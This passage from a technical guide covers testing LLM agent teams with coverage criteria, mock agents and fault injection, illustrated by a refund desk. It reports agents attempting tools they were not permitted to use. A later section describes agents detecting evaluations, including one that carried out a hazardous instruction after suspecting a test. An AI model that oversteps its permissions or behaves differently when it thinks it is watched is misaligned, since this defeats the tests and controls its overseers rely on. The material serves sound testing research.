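The loop removes an item only after it appears in a trace, because a plan that includes a handoff doesn't show that the handoff happened. Each plan also has to end in one of the desk's real outcomes. Otherwise, the planner would cover open-case with a one-step workflow that leaves the customer waiting.

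### Coverage in existing agent teams

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, ran a similar loop on ten agent teams without a planner, taking the items from a graph instead. The teams came from OpenAI's examples and public projects that use the same toolkit. A program read each team's code and drew a graph of which agents could use which tools and which agents could delegate to others. The graphs gave 403 items, which they call obligations: 49 agents to reach, 65 permitted uses of a tool by an agent, 248 restricted uses and 41 delegation paths.

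For each item, a language model wrote a customer request intended to trigger it. The program rejected any request that named the tool or agent, ran the others, and checked the trace for the item. If the item was missing, the program gave the language model a description of what had happened and had it try again, up to five attempts in all.

| What the request should trigger | Observed | Share |
|---|---|---|
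| A permitted tool use | 45 of 65 | 69% |
| A delegation from one agent to another | 31 of 41 | 76% |
| An attempt to use a restricted tool | 23 of 248 | 9% |

Higher figures in the first two rows mean better coverage. Each item observed in the last row is a violation, and six of the ten teams had at least one. In a financial research team, for example, a request for a complete answer with verification could lead the agent that plans the research to try the verifier's tools itself.

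The 9% figure needs careful reading because, when a request produced no violation, the agent may have followed its rules or may never have received the request. In an airline's customer service team, a request to change seats went straight to the seat-booking agent, so the agent that answers general questions could not misuse the booking tool.

The violations are also less alarming than they sound, because an agent in the original software normally can't call a tool that its developer hasn't given it. In all ten teams, the number of restricted uses equals the number of agent-tool pairs that the code doesn't permit. The test program supplied a stand-in for each restricted tool to record any attempt to use it. The 23 violations therefore show where an agent would overstep if it had access, which is useful to know before a developer gives it more tools.

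Most of the missed tool uses and delegations were two or more handoffs from the agent that received the request, or involved specialists with overlapping jobs. Kahani and Bagherzadeh suggest giving the request writer an explicit route. A planner's workflow is such a route, but they didn't test whether one would help. They ran each evaluation once and used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, both to write the requests and to run the agents, so the percentages could differ considerably for current models. The full evaluation took about 11 hours and 3,637 calls to the request-writing model.

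A graph is easier to obtain than a planning model because a program can extract it from code, and it includes tools and restrictions that the refund desk's planning model leaves out. But it contains no preconditions. A graph of the refund desk would show that policy and fraud check both pass work to payment, but not that payment must wait for both. Tests could therefore cover every connection in the graph even if the payment agent sent money without waiting for both clearances. It makes sense to take the list of what to test from the graph and the routes from the planner.

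### Constraint solvers and problems in bulk

When the tester already knows which actions a workflow should contain, a constraint solver can do part of the planner's job. The tester gives each action a number for its place in the sequence and states which numbers must be smaller. For a paid refund, the constraints are:

```
open-case < find-order
find-order < approve      find-order < clear
approve < pay             clear < pay
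pay < notify-paid
```

If the six actions take the numbers 1 to 6, the solver finds the same two workflows as the planner. It can't infer that a paid refund needs a fraud check, because the tester has already chosen the actions. But solvers handle clock times easily, so they work well for approval deadlines that the refund desk's planning model can't express.

*Testing and Understanding Erroneous Planning in LLM Agents through Synthesized User Inputs* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used this approach in PDoctor, an early tool for testing single agents. PDoctor built requests from sentences such as "network diagnosis comes after network status check". After adding each sentence, it used the Z3 constraint solver to check that some order of tasks could satisfy all the sentences so far. The agent's tools were mocks that only recorded when the agent called them. Any order of calls that met the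 constraints passed.

With three to five tasks per request, agents using GPT-4 made errors in 22% to 36% of tests, and agents using GPT-3.5 in 54% to 62%. Those models are long out of date, but the timing is still informative. PDoctor needed about 0.07 seconds to create a test, while the slowest agent took an average of 32 seconds to run one, so generating more workflows adds little time compared with running them.

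Kang's program, NL2Flow, generates random planning problems in bulk and writes each in both PDDL and plain English. The user sets parameters such as the number of actions, how many inputs and outputs each has, and how often one action depends on another. Kang made 2,296 problems with two to five main actions to measure how well language models plan. On solvable problems, the model that produced valid plans most often did so about 85% of the time, and its plans were as short as possible 69% of the time.

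Random problems could be useful to a developer whose orchestrator has to work for many customers, since they vary the structure of the work more widely than a few handwritten examples. They won't test a company's refund rules. Problems with no solution are especially interesting because all the language models in Kang's experiment had difficulty recognising them, and a planner can supply the correct answer without a human label. At the refund desk, the equivalent is a request that the team can't fulfil under the rules, so the right response is to stop and explain.

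### Turning a workflow into a runnable test

A planner's output contains names such as find-order and pay, but the team needs a customer's message and a database. For the workflow in which the clearance comes before the approval, a complete test might look like this:

| Part of the test | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | "The lamp I ordered arrived cracked. Can I have my money back?" |
| Initial data | A $40 order, delivered five days ago and not yet refunded; a customer with no fraud warnings |
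| Events to look for | For pay, a call to the payment tool with this order's number; similar definitions for the other actions |
| Required order | Order found before clearance and approval; both before payment; payment before letter |
| Order to cover | Clearance before approval |
| Expected result | One payment of $40 and one letter confirming it |

The initial data make the start state true and steer the agents toward the planned choices. This order clearly qualifies for a refund, so a policy agent that refuses it has made a mistake. An order delivered on the last day of the return period would be a poor choice, because a refusal might be reasonable and the test would reveal little about payment.

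The "required order" row contains the company's rules, and any trace that breaks them fails. The "order to cover" row only records which route the tester wanted to see. If a test combines the two, it will report a failure whenever the approval arrives before the clearance, although the desk's rules allow that order.

Each workflow should have several requests with different wording, because a single wording is weak evidence about the workflow. When Ji and colleagues investigated samples of errors, they first repeated each request unchanged to find the errors that occurred by chance. For another 28% to 50% of the sample, depending on the agent, the run was correct after they changed some of the words but kept the same constraints. Some of these successes may also be due to luck, since the program tried several rewordings and stopped at the first that worked.

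Automatically rewriting requests can also hide a problem. In one of Kahani and Bagherzadeh's tests, an assistant was supposed to hand over customers who preferred Spanish to a Spanish-speaking agent. The first three requests asked for help in Spanish, and the assistant answered them all itself. It made the handoff only after the fourth, which asked it to reply in Spanish or connect the customer with someone who could. The coverage report counts this as a success, but a developer should be more interested in the first three attempts, especially the one in which a customer asked for Spanish and got an answer in English. The tester should therefore keep and review the traces of failed attempts.

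### When the team takes another valid route

Suppose the tester wants to see the four-step refusal, but the orchestrator sends the order to policy and fraud check at the same time. The trace then contains a clearance that the planner left out because a refusal doesn't need one. The customer still gets the right answer, and no rule forbids the extra check, but a test that compares the trace with the plan line by line would wrongly report a failure.

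A better method is to replay the trace in the planning model, where a program can check each action's preconditions in turn and the goal at the end. If two agents work at the same time, the program should check preconditions when an action starts and apply effects when the action finishes, so that a payment can't pass the check while the clearance it requires is still in progress.

Kang calls a plan sound if the team could carry it out, valid if it is sound and reaches the goal, and optimal if it is valid and has the lowest cost. The refusal with an extra fraud check is valid, so it should pass even though it is not optimal. If unnecessary steps are expensive, the tester can set a separate limit on them.

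If the replay stops at an action whose preconditions don't hold, someone has to find out why. The payment agent may have paid without a clearance, or the planning model may be missing a legitimate alternative, such as a manager's override. Memon and colleagues' tests checked the program's state after every step and stopped at the first error, because later clicks might land on the wrong window. An agent team's test should also stop early if the next action would send real money. In a test environment, letting the run continue can show whether another agent notices the mistake.

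A valid detour passes the test but may leave the intended item uncovered. For example, if the tester planned to delay the approval until after the clearance and the orchestrator never requested a clearance, the run does not test that delay. The tester should record the items that occurred and try again. Rewording the request may help when the route depends on what the customer wants, but no customer message can reliably make the fraud check finish before the policy agent does. To force that order, the tester can replace the policy agent with a mock agent that waits for the clearance before it answers.

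## Building mock agents and placing them in a workflow

Mock agents are older than language-model agents. In *Unit Testing in Multi-agent Systems using Mock Agents and Aspects* (2006), Coelho, Kulesza and colleagues adapted the idea from mocks in ordinary software testing. Their agents were Java programs that exchanged messages under a fixed protocol.

In this design, a mock agent communicates only with the agent under test. The mock follows one plan, a test script that lists the messages to send and the replies to expect. At the end, the test queries the mock to check whether the agent replied correctly.

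### Listing roles and writing scripts

To decide which scripts to write, the tester lists the roles the agent under test plays, such as buyer or seller, and then the other roles that interact with each. For every partner role, the tester writes a script in which everything goes well, lists the ways the partner might deviate from it, and writes another script for each deviation. Coelho and colleagues recommend combining this procedure with other techniques because no single technique produces a thorough set of tests. A planner helps with listing the roles because every handoff in a workflow identifies a partner.

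Their worked example is an agent that sells books. In the successful scenario, a mock buyer asks for a price, accepts the offer and receives confirmation of the sale. In the exceptional scenario, the mock asks for the price of one book and then tries to buy another. It is scripted to wait up to six seconds for the price and up to another six for a message that the sale has failed.

A mock can contain bugs too. In the partial listing of this script, the line that records "OK" runs even after a missing or wrong reply, so it appears to overwrite the failure. Running each new mock against a deliberately faulty agent is a quick way to check that the test can fail.

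The agents run at the same time as the test, so the test also needs a way to detect when their exchange has ended. A program called the Agent Monitor keeps three lists: agents that exist but have not started, agents that are running, and mock agents that have finished their scripts. When a mock agent enters the third list, the monitor notifies the test, which requests the result. Coelho and colleagues kept the normal agent platform, whereas an earlier method used a special platform that ran agents in sequence and so could not expose failures caused by timing.

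When a mock agent joins a whole team, the stopping rule has to change so that the test continues until the team reaches an outcome or a time limit expires. For example, a mock fraud check finishes its script when it clears the order, but the team still has to handle the payment and the letter.

### Four kinds of mock

The main alternatives to a fixed script for a mock's behaviour differ in how much they cost to run, how exactly they repeat between runs, and how closely they resemble the real agent.

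| Kind of mock | Running cost | Repeatability | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Almost nothing, once someone has written it | Same messages every time | Low; it can't answer a question the script didn't foresee |
| Recorded reply | Almost nothing, once a run exists to copy | Same messages every time | Real content, but from one past case |
| Language model playing a role | At least one model call per reply | Wording and sometimes content vary | Can handle unexpected requests, but may be too helpful |
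| Real agent with altered messages | The full cost of the agent | The fault repeats, but the agent's messages vary | Highest |

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that saves the input and output whenever an agent calls a model, calls a tool or makes a routing decision. A later test can replay every output, or replay some and run the other steps with new code, which Chawla and Koul call cut-point replay. In one of their six example incidents, an agent issues a refund whose amount comes from the order number. The test replays the model's faulty request, runs the current version of the refund tool, and checks that the tool blocks the payment.

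Replaying all six incidents took 3.5 milliseconds, made no model calls and gave identical results 20 times in a row. The incidents used a simulated model, so this confirms that the replay mechanism works but doesn't show how well it handles a real model.

A second experiment shows why the component under test has to actually run during the test. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the corrected tools and tested each one. Cut-point replay detected 51 of the changes, and none of those it missed let the recorded unsafe action through. Replaying every output detected none, because the changed code never ran. Most of the changes that cut-point replay missed had no effect on the single recorded input, so one recording gives narrow coverage.

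Recordings are hard to use as mocks when the other agents in the team are live. *Chronicle* stops with an error if a replayed step occurs more or fewer times than it did originally, but a live orchestrator may reasonably request a fraud check twice. *Chronicle* also can't record tool calls that run in parallel, and a replayed step may be wrong if the original depended on a clock or database.

A mock agent played by a language model can respond to whatever the team sends. Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026), in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, used such mocks at the software company SAP to test orchestrators that choose among up to 200 agents, because running 200 production agents would have been expensive and hard to control. Each mock published an agent card, a description of its skills that an orchestrator reads when deciding which agent to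 call. The mocks shared one prompt, which the test program filled in with each mock's identity and the correct answers for the current scenario.

A mock agent uses a single model call to check whether a request identifies the right machine, order or customer. If it does, the mock returns the requested part of the prepared answer. Otherwise it declines or asks for more detail. The model is prompted not to invent data. Identifiers often come from an earlier agent's reply, so an orchestrator that skips that agent can't get the next answer.

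Some mocks were designed to give incomplete answers. In one scenario, a customer asks whether equipment will last through a two-week production run, and the equipment agent's first reply covers only its present condition. To get the full answer, the orchestrator has to notice that the forecast is missing and ask a more specific question.

Dhanyamraju and colleagues compared an orchestrator that plans all its calls in advance with one that decides step by step. On simple requests, the final responses contained 91% to 96% of the expected content when fewer than ten agents were available, but only 36% to 54% with 200. The tests with 200 agents used different scenarios, so the number of agents may not explain the whole drop. With 200 agents, in the scenarios with incomplete answers, the step-by-step orchestrator scored 59% and the planning one 32%, though the margins of error were close to 30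 points. The score measures completeness, so invented material in a response does not lower it.

The mocks are described as deterministic, but a language model still decides whether each request qualifies. Before relying on that decision, a tester should send the same borderline requests several times and check that the outcome doesn't change.

The last kind of mock leaves the real agent running and changes what passes in or out of it. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) introduces MCP-Injector, which sits between an agent and its tools. It forwards each call to the real tool, may alter the response, and logs what it did. A fixed random seed makes the schedule of faults repeatable. The injector can also pass everything through unchanged, so the tester can check whether its presence alone affects the run.

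### Choosing the injection point

The tester can intervene at four places in a workflow: messages between agents, model calls, tool calls and whole agents. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that covers the first three. To replace a whole agent, the tester has to register a mock with the orchestrator in the real agent's place.

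| Injection point | What stays real | Refund desk example |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agent | The other five agents | A mock fraud check clears the order late |
| Message between agents | Both agents | The policy agent's approval never reaches payment |
| Model call | The agent's code and tools | The policy agent's model returns an unreadable reply |
| Tool reply | The agent and its model | The order lookup times out |

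The injection point determines what the test can reveal. If a mock replaces the policy agent, the test shows how the payment agent handles a bad approval but reveals nothing about the policy agent's prompt. If the order lookup fails, the test shows how the records agent reacts and what it passes on. llmmas-otel can currently delay, drop or shorten a message, but it can't replace a refusal with a plausible approval. Injecting that fault requires a mock agent or an addition to the tool.

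Replacing a model's replies can bring an agent to a particular point in a conversation. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how BMW and Amazon Web Services did this with an assistant for drivers. A mocked model has the same interface as the real one but returns prepared text or tool calls. In one test, the mocked model greets the driver, asks permission to diagnose the car, fetches the vehicle and customer records, and reports that everything is fine. The real model then takes over. The driver asks for winter tires next Monday, and the test checks the trace for a search of available appointments and a booking with the right appointment number.

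The test also checks that the reason for the booking is "install winter tires". If the comparison is word for word, an equally good reason such as "fit winter tires" would fail. Checking the appointment number exactly and the reason more loosely would avoid this.

Kohl and colleagues also mocked tool replies for an agent that investigates faults in cloud services, because creating a real fault would have required special test accounts. The mocked tools returned data consistent with a known cause, such as a changed network rule, and the test checked whether the agent identified that cause. Kohl and colleagues warn that an integration test reveals little if every component is mocked, as happened when Chawla and Koul replayed every output. Kohl and colleagues base their claim that the approach saves time on developers' experience and give no measured comparison.

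Some tool replies must depend on what happened earlier in the run. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) used a language model to write replies for 281 tools, following each scenario. The agents called the tools through the same interface they would use in production, without the risk of changing real customer data. For the refund desk's payment tool, a small program that keeps a balance would be safer than a language model, which could reply as if an earlier payment had never been made.

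### Keeping normal and disturbed runs comparable

In llmmas-otel, a trace consists of nested records called spans. One span covers the whole run, and each span inside it covers a phase, an agent's turn, a message, a tool call or a model call. The developer marks these places in the existing code once. The tester runs the workflow without faults, then switches on a rule such as "delay messages from planner to coder" and runs it again.

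When a rule matches, the tool applies the fault and adds labels to the existing span, including the fault type and the rule that caused it. A delayed message therefore remains an ordinary message span in its usual place in the trace, so the tester can match it to the same message in the normal run and compare what follows.

This gives both traces the same format, but the agents' routes still vary from run to run, so Seyedghorban and colleagues ran each of 30 programming tasks five times under each condition. The tool doesn't compare the traces, so the tester has to read them or write a program to compare them.

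In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed some of the variation by running five agent teams on one locally hosted model at temperature zero and pairing each of 250 disturbed runs with a normal run on the same input. A program then checked that every fault had left the expected sign in the trace.

Delays to handoffs were the hardest to confirm. Delaying a tool's reply by 15 seconds made the typical call take 15.0 seconds longer. The same delay to a handoff changed its measured duration by −3 to +26 seconds, because the measurement included the receiving agent's work. A tester therefore can't rely on the measured duration to show that a delay happened, so the injector should log when it held the message and when it released it.

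### A late clearance at the refund desk

Suppose the tester wants to know whether the payment agent waits for a fraud clearance that arrives well after the approval. For the earlier request about the $40 lamp, the planner supplies the workflow `open-case`, `find-order`, `approve`, `clear`, `pay`, `notify-paid`. A mock with the same name, description and message format replaces the fraud check, and the other five agents are real.

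| When | What the mock sends | What the mock asserts |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a fraud check arrives | The usual acknowledgement, if the real agent sends one | The request has the right order number and customer, and includes the order details from records |
| The approval reaches payment | Nothing; it starts a two-minute timer | The fraud check request has already arrived |
| A repeated request arrives during the wait | Another acknowledgement | The repeat concerns the same order |
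| The timer ends | "Cleared", with the order number, once for each request | Nothing new |

If the orchestrator consults policy first and requests the fraud check only after the approval, the second assertion fails. The team has followed a different but valid order, and the run does not test the delay.

The third row lets the test cover a possible double payment. A real fraud check would probably answer both requests, and two clearances might lead the payment agent to pay twice. If the mock ignored the repeated request, the test would never create that situation.

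The mock can't check the whole run because it gets no information about the payment, so a separate program has to check the trace against the required order and expected result already listed for this workflow. If the desk's rules allow it to give up before two minutes have passed, the expected result has to allow for that.

It helps to run the request with the real fraud check, with a mock that clears the order promptly, and with a mock that clears it late. If the team behaves differently with the prompt mock than with the real check, the mock is probably a poor imitation. Differences in the team's behavior between the prompt and late mocks are evidence of the delay's effect.

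For this test, llmmas-otel could instead delay the real agent's message. That would take less work than building a mock if the real fraud check always clears this customer. The mock is better when the delay must start when another event occurs, such as the approval, or when the tester wants to check the incoming request. A fixed script is enough for the mock because the fraud check receives only one kind of request. If the payment agent might ask follow-up questions, a language model could answer them while ordinary code controls the decision and the timer.

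### Mocks that are too helpful

A mock can make a team look better than it is. The best evidence comes from language models that simulate customers, which, like mock agents, have the difficulty of keeping to a role and to private instructions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were more cooperative and uniform than the people, and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with the simulators than with people.

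A mock colleague can be too tidy in the same way, always replying at once, in perfect format and with every field included. Dhanyamraju and colleagues acknowledge that their mocks answered faster than production agents would, which left less time for urgent requests to arrive during other work. To avoid this, the refund desk's tester can use past traces to copy the real fraud check's response times and range of wording, including its vague replies.

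Mocks can also leak information that the team was supposed to find. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks, with seven language models playing the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 64% to 80% depending on which model played the customer. In 24% of the successful runs, the simulated customer had broken its instructions.

Most often, the customer volunteered information before the agent asked for it. This barely changed the success rate, but in successful runs the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. A tester looking only at success rates would miss that the agent had skipped part of the job. At the refund desk, a clearance that says "wait for the policy decision before paying" would similarly reveal the rule under test. Requiring each request to identify the right item, as Dhanyamraju and colleagues do, is a good defence.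 So is limiting each reply to the fields that the real agent returns.

A more expensive model doesn't necessarily follow its instructions more faithfully. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 18 cents per conversation and followed its instructions throughout in 78% of conversations. The open model Gemma-31B cost under two cents and did so in 85%. Another language model judged the conversations and was sometimes too lenient. A mechanical check found 54 phone-support runs in which the customer had failed to take a required action, and the judge had passed 23 of them on every criterion.

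### Mocks that leave their script

A role-playing model can also do something the tester never asked for. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), simulated customers with basic instructions failed to carry out 137 of 500 workflows. Half of the errors were what the paper calls goal drift, such as skipping a step, turning to a fallback too early or doing tasks out of order. The paper's method for keeping the model on track cut failed workflows to 34.

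Simpler roles cause less trouble. *BizAgentBench* (2026) found that its simulated customer broke the rules of the exchange on 4 of 50 tasks, and on none after a new prompt specified the order of actions and when to let the agent respond. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a manual review judged only 4 of 312 simulated replies to be wrong. At that rate, if errors were independent, about one in eight conversations of ten simulated replies would contain at least one error.

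These errors matter more when the mock is supposed to cause a specific fault. If a fraud check that is meant to reply late instead apologises and clears the order early, the team passes without having faced the delay. Keeping the timing and the decision in ordinary code prevents this. The test should also check the mock's log to confirm that it sent the intended message at the intended time, and repeat any run in which it did not.

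### Agents that recognise a test

The agents under test may notice that something is artificial. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The newest model in each of the three commercial families did best, and later models may do better. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, since a model may not think about the question unless asked.

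Models sometimes raise the possibility that they are being tested without being prompted. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) placed five agents in a simulated company chat workspace to assign staff to a project, and the agents often remarked that they might be in an evaluation. In the robot-control tests of *SayDo* (2026), the model's visible reasoning suggested that it suspected a test in 19% of hazardous tasks that took a single turn, and in 6% of those where it controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others.

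That difference doesn't prove that suspicion made the model safer, because the two groups may have contained different tasks. In one episode, the model concluded that it was in a simulated evaluation where refusing might be the right answer, but carried out the hazardous instruction anyway. Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *models may behave worse when eval aware*, reports that models sometimes take harmful actions after reasoning that a scenario is fictional. Taraz and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute report on agents that explained away evidence that they were dealing with real people on the real internet.

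At the refund desk, a payment agent that suspects a test might check the clearance more carefully than usual, or it might pay without checking because it believes no money will move.

Some of the clues are easy to remove. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated habitat, and placeholder names and equipment readings of zero revealed that early versions were simulated. Among other changes, the researchers corrected the names and ran the equipment for a simulated day before the agents arrived. In 672 later episodes, no agent's written report claimed that the habitat was a simulation, though an agent could have suspected it without reporting it. At the refund desk, similar clues would be a customer called "Test User", an order numbered r1 and a database with no other orders.

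Other clues are harder to remove. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose the more realistic of two transcripts, one from a simulated safety test and one from real use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the test 10% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 chose it 2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

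Before the test continued, they then had the target model criticise each simulated message and choose the most realistic version. This raised the figures to 26% and 7%, but it required many more model calls, and the tests matched their instructions less closely. The looser match is a serious drawback for fault injection, because making a message more natural might remove the fault. For coding tasks, they also placed the model inside the software that developers use to run it as an agent. The figure for Sonnet 4.6 rose from 9% to 21%, but the figure for Opus 4.8 rose only from 2% to 3%.

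In those tests, another language model invented the whole situation. Placing a single mock in a working team keeps the orchestrator, the other agents and most of the messages real, which should give the agents fewer clues that they are being tested, although those tests did not include that arrangement. The tester can search the traces for remarks about tests or simulations and compare the runs that contain them with the rest. Discarding those runs would be a mistake, because agents in the remaining runs may have had the same suspicion without mentioning it.

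## Choosing which faults to inject and when

The late fraud clearance is one fault at one of the 16 steps in the refund desk's three workflows. Several things can go wrong at each step, so the tester needs a list of faults and a way to choose among them.

### A catalogue of faults

| Kind | Fault | Example at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Silence | The policy agent's approval never reaches payment |
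| Delivery | Delay | The fraud clearance arrives two minutes after the approval |
| Delivery | Duplication | Payment receives the same approval twice |
| Delivery | Reordering | Policy approves $40, then corrects it to $35, and payment receives the correction first |
| Content | Malformed content | The clearance breaks off before the order number |
| Content | Stale data | Records reports an order as unpaid, using a copy made before an earlier refund |
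| Content | Plausible wrong answer | Records reports that a $40 lamp cost $45 |
| Behaviour | Action outside the role | Fraud check approves the refund itself and tells payment to send the money |
| Behaviour | Endless delegation | Policy keeps returning the case to records for one more detail |

In a delivery fault, the message is correct but arrives late, twice, out of order or not at all. In a content fault, the message arrives normally but is wrong or unusable. In a behaviour fault, an agent does something it shouldn't. Stale data can be a delivery fault, if an old message arrives again, or a content fault, if a new message contains an old record.

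The groups need different defences. Ordinary code can enforce a deadline or discard a duplicate message, but catching a wrong price requires a second source to compare it with. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of defence on 106 failed runs. Resending lost messages and discarding duplicates rescued 68% of the runs, and checking the evidence rescued the other 32%, with no overlap.

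When an action changes something outside the team, a missing reply needs two tests, one with the failure before the action takes effect and one with the failure after. Suppose the payment agent tells the bank to send $40 and hears nothing. If the connection broke before the transfer, the agent has to try again. If it broke afterwards, trying again pays the customer twice. The agent can't tell which happened from the missing reply alone. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) therefore injected crashes both just before and just after an action took effect, and kept a separate record of what had happened. The first set of trials didn't log whether a reply was lost or merely late, so a second set was needed to record this.

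An injected wrong answer is usually more revealing if it is only slightly wrong. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) altered the replies from an agent's tools by either changing a value slightly or scrambling it completely. Three OpenAI models, all now old, gave a wrong final answer in 24 of 45 runs with the slightly changed values and 7 of 45 with the scrambled ones.

### Two published lists

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines 15 faults and injects them in three ways. Four faults come from rewriting prompts, for example to make a task contradictory or to merge two agents' roles. Eight come from altering what an agent produces or remembers, such as its plan, its tool calls or the conversation so far. The other three come from copying messages or sending them to the wrong agent.

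Zhou and colleagues sort faults by what the receiving agent observes. They drew on 31 technical standards and earlier studies, and arrived at seven families of message fault. The two lists cover different parts of the catalogue:

| Fault | Jia and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Absent | Availability |
| Delay | Absent | Timeliness |
| Duplication | Message storm | Multiplicity |
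| Reordering | Absent | Ordering and freshness |
| Malformed content | Tool calls only | Completeness; contract validity |
| Stale data | Absent | Ordering and freshness |
| Plausible wrong answer | Hallucination; wrong tool parameter | Semantic integrity |
| Action outside the role | Role ambiguity, a possible cause | Absent |
| Endless delegation | Message cycle | Absent |

*MAS-FIRE* includes no faults that delay or lose an approval. Jia and colleagues could also inject its message faults into only one of their three teams, because the other two had no separate messaging component.

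Zhou and colleagues exclude errors that begin in an agent's own reasoning and treat repeated work as a consequence of a fault. They never disturb the first message to the team, because losing it can prevent the agents from starting. This exclusion makes sense in a study of collaboration, but a refund desk should test the loss of that message, because a request that never reaches intake leaves a customer waiting.

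Neither list guarantees that an agent will act outside its role. *ASCon* (2026) gives the example of a code-writing agent that starts criticising other agents' work, which is the critic's job. Merging two roles in a prompt may not produce such behaviour, but a mock fraud-check agent can send its unauthorised approval in every run.

Results from Zhou and colleagues also support injecting faults into messages rather than into the underlying network. When they disturbed the lower layers of communication in 3,600 runs, 36% of the runs showed none of the message-level symptoms they were tracking. Retries consistently produced duplicate messages, but duplicated network packets did not. A realistic duplicate at the refund desk is therefore a second approval that follows a repeated request, rather than two copies arriving at once.

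### Specifying the trigger

A trigger tells the injector when to act. The rules in llmmas-otel, the tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues, can match a phase of the work, the acting agent, the sender, the receiver and the channel. Zhang and colleagues also specify which input and which call to disturb, such as the second call to a tool. For the workflow in which the clearance comes first, a complete rule might be:

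```
fault:     drop the message
step:      approve
sender:    policy
receiver:  payment
after:     payment has received the clearance
match:     first approval for this order
lasts:     once
```

Without the "after" line, the injector might drop an approval that arrived before the clearance, which is a different test. Using a clock instead would be unreliable because agents take different amounts of time on each run, so "30 seconds after the start" could fall at a different step. Message counts can also be unreliable. For example, if the policy agent first asks the payment agent a question, the approval becomes the policy agent's second message.

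Even a precise trigger may never fire. Zhou and colleagues scheduled a fault in 16,200 runs for their main experiment, but excluded 318 from their analysis because they ended before reaching the chosen message. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, the study that introduced MCP-Injector, 55 of 450 runs scheduled for faults received none, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Excluding those runs increased the measured drop in task scores from 60% to 67%. The refund desk's tester should record such a run as "fault not applied" rather than as a pass.

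### How long the fault lasts

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* distinguishes three fault durations. A transient fault soon disappears on its own, an intermittent one comes and goes, and a permanent one recurs until someone fixes its cause. AgentChaos, a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), offers similar schedules and adds a burst, in which the first three calls fail and later ones succeed. It links each schedule to a likely cause: a network glitch for a single failure, an unreliable connection for intermittent ones, a rate limit for a burst and an expired access key for a permanent fault.

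How long a fault lasts changes what the team should do. If one fraud check request is lost, retrying is enough. If three in a row are lost, a team that gives up after three attempts won't get a result. With an intermittent fault that affects 30% of calls independently, all three attempts fail only 2.7% of the time, so most runs would not test what happens when the team runs out of attempts. If the fraud check never answers, more requests are useless, and the team should stop and report the problem.

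An intermittent schedule also works poorly within a single refund, because most messages are sent only once. Scripting the exact sequence, such as "lose the first two requests and deliver the third", gives a clearer test. Random schedules make more sense over hundreds of refunds.

### Choosing realistic faults

A tester whose system is new can start from public records. To set the mix of faults for MCP-Injector, the researchers collected 57,240 issue and pull-request threads, in which developers report bugs and propose fixes, from 1,774 public repositories. The repositories contained tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. GPT-4o classified each thread by the type of failure and its duration. Nearly three quarters of the threads described no failure. After the researchers also set aside the unclear cases, 13,824 reports determined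 the mix:

| Type of failure | Share of the mix |
|---|---|
| Explicit error message | 71.2% |
| Wrong or invalid content | 19.1% |
| Delay or no reply | 9.7% |

Permanent failures made up 91.3% of the mix and transient ones only 0.75%. These are shares of reports, so they don't measure how often each failure happens in operation. The researchers acknowledge that GitHub issues over-represent persistent, reproducible failures, so they call their mix a stress profile. A developer whose request works on the second try has little reason to file a report. Iannillo, the MCP-Injector study's first author, had earlier written in *ChaosLLM* that most production incidents are transient, but gave no figures.

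Other failures are probably under-reported too. People can't report a plausible wrong answer unless they notice it, and they are unlikely to use a tool's repository to report a bad handoff between two agents.

Records about agent software have some of the same gaps. For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) gathered 13,602 issues and pull requests from 40 projects, using a filter that removed reports nobody could reproduce. They analysed 385 of these and showed the resulting list of faults to 145 practitioners. Most (84%) said it covered what they had encountered, but the suggested additions included errors of meaning and coordination problems between agents, which are among the faults that matter most to someone testing a team.

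Traces can reveal errors that no one reports. *MASIF* (2026) classified local errors in the traces of agent teams, and the most common were failed tool use (24.5%) and wrong actions (23.0%). In about 35% of cases, the agent corrected its own error or worked around it, so a user might never have known about it.

Once the refund desk is running, its own traces and incidents are the best source of faults to inject. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends reviewing test scenarios every quarter and adding failures found in production. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests either replaying a failure from an earlier trial or altering a correct message from a normal run to match one of the 14 failure modes in MAST. Altering a real clearance keeps its usual wording and format.

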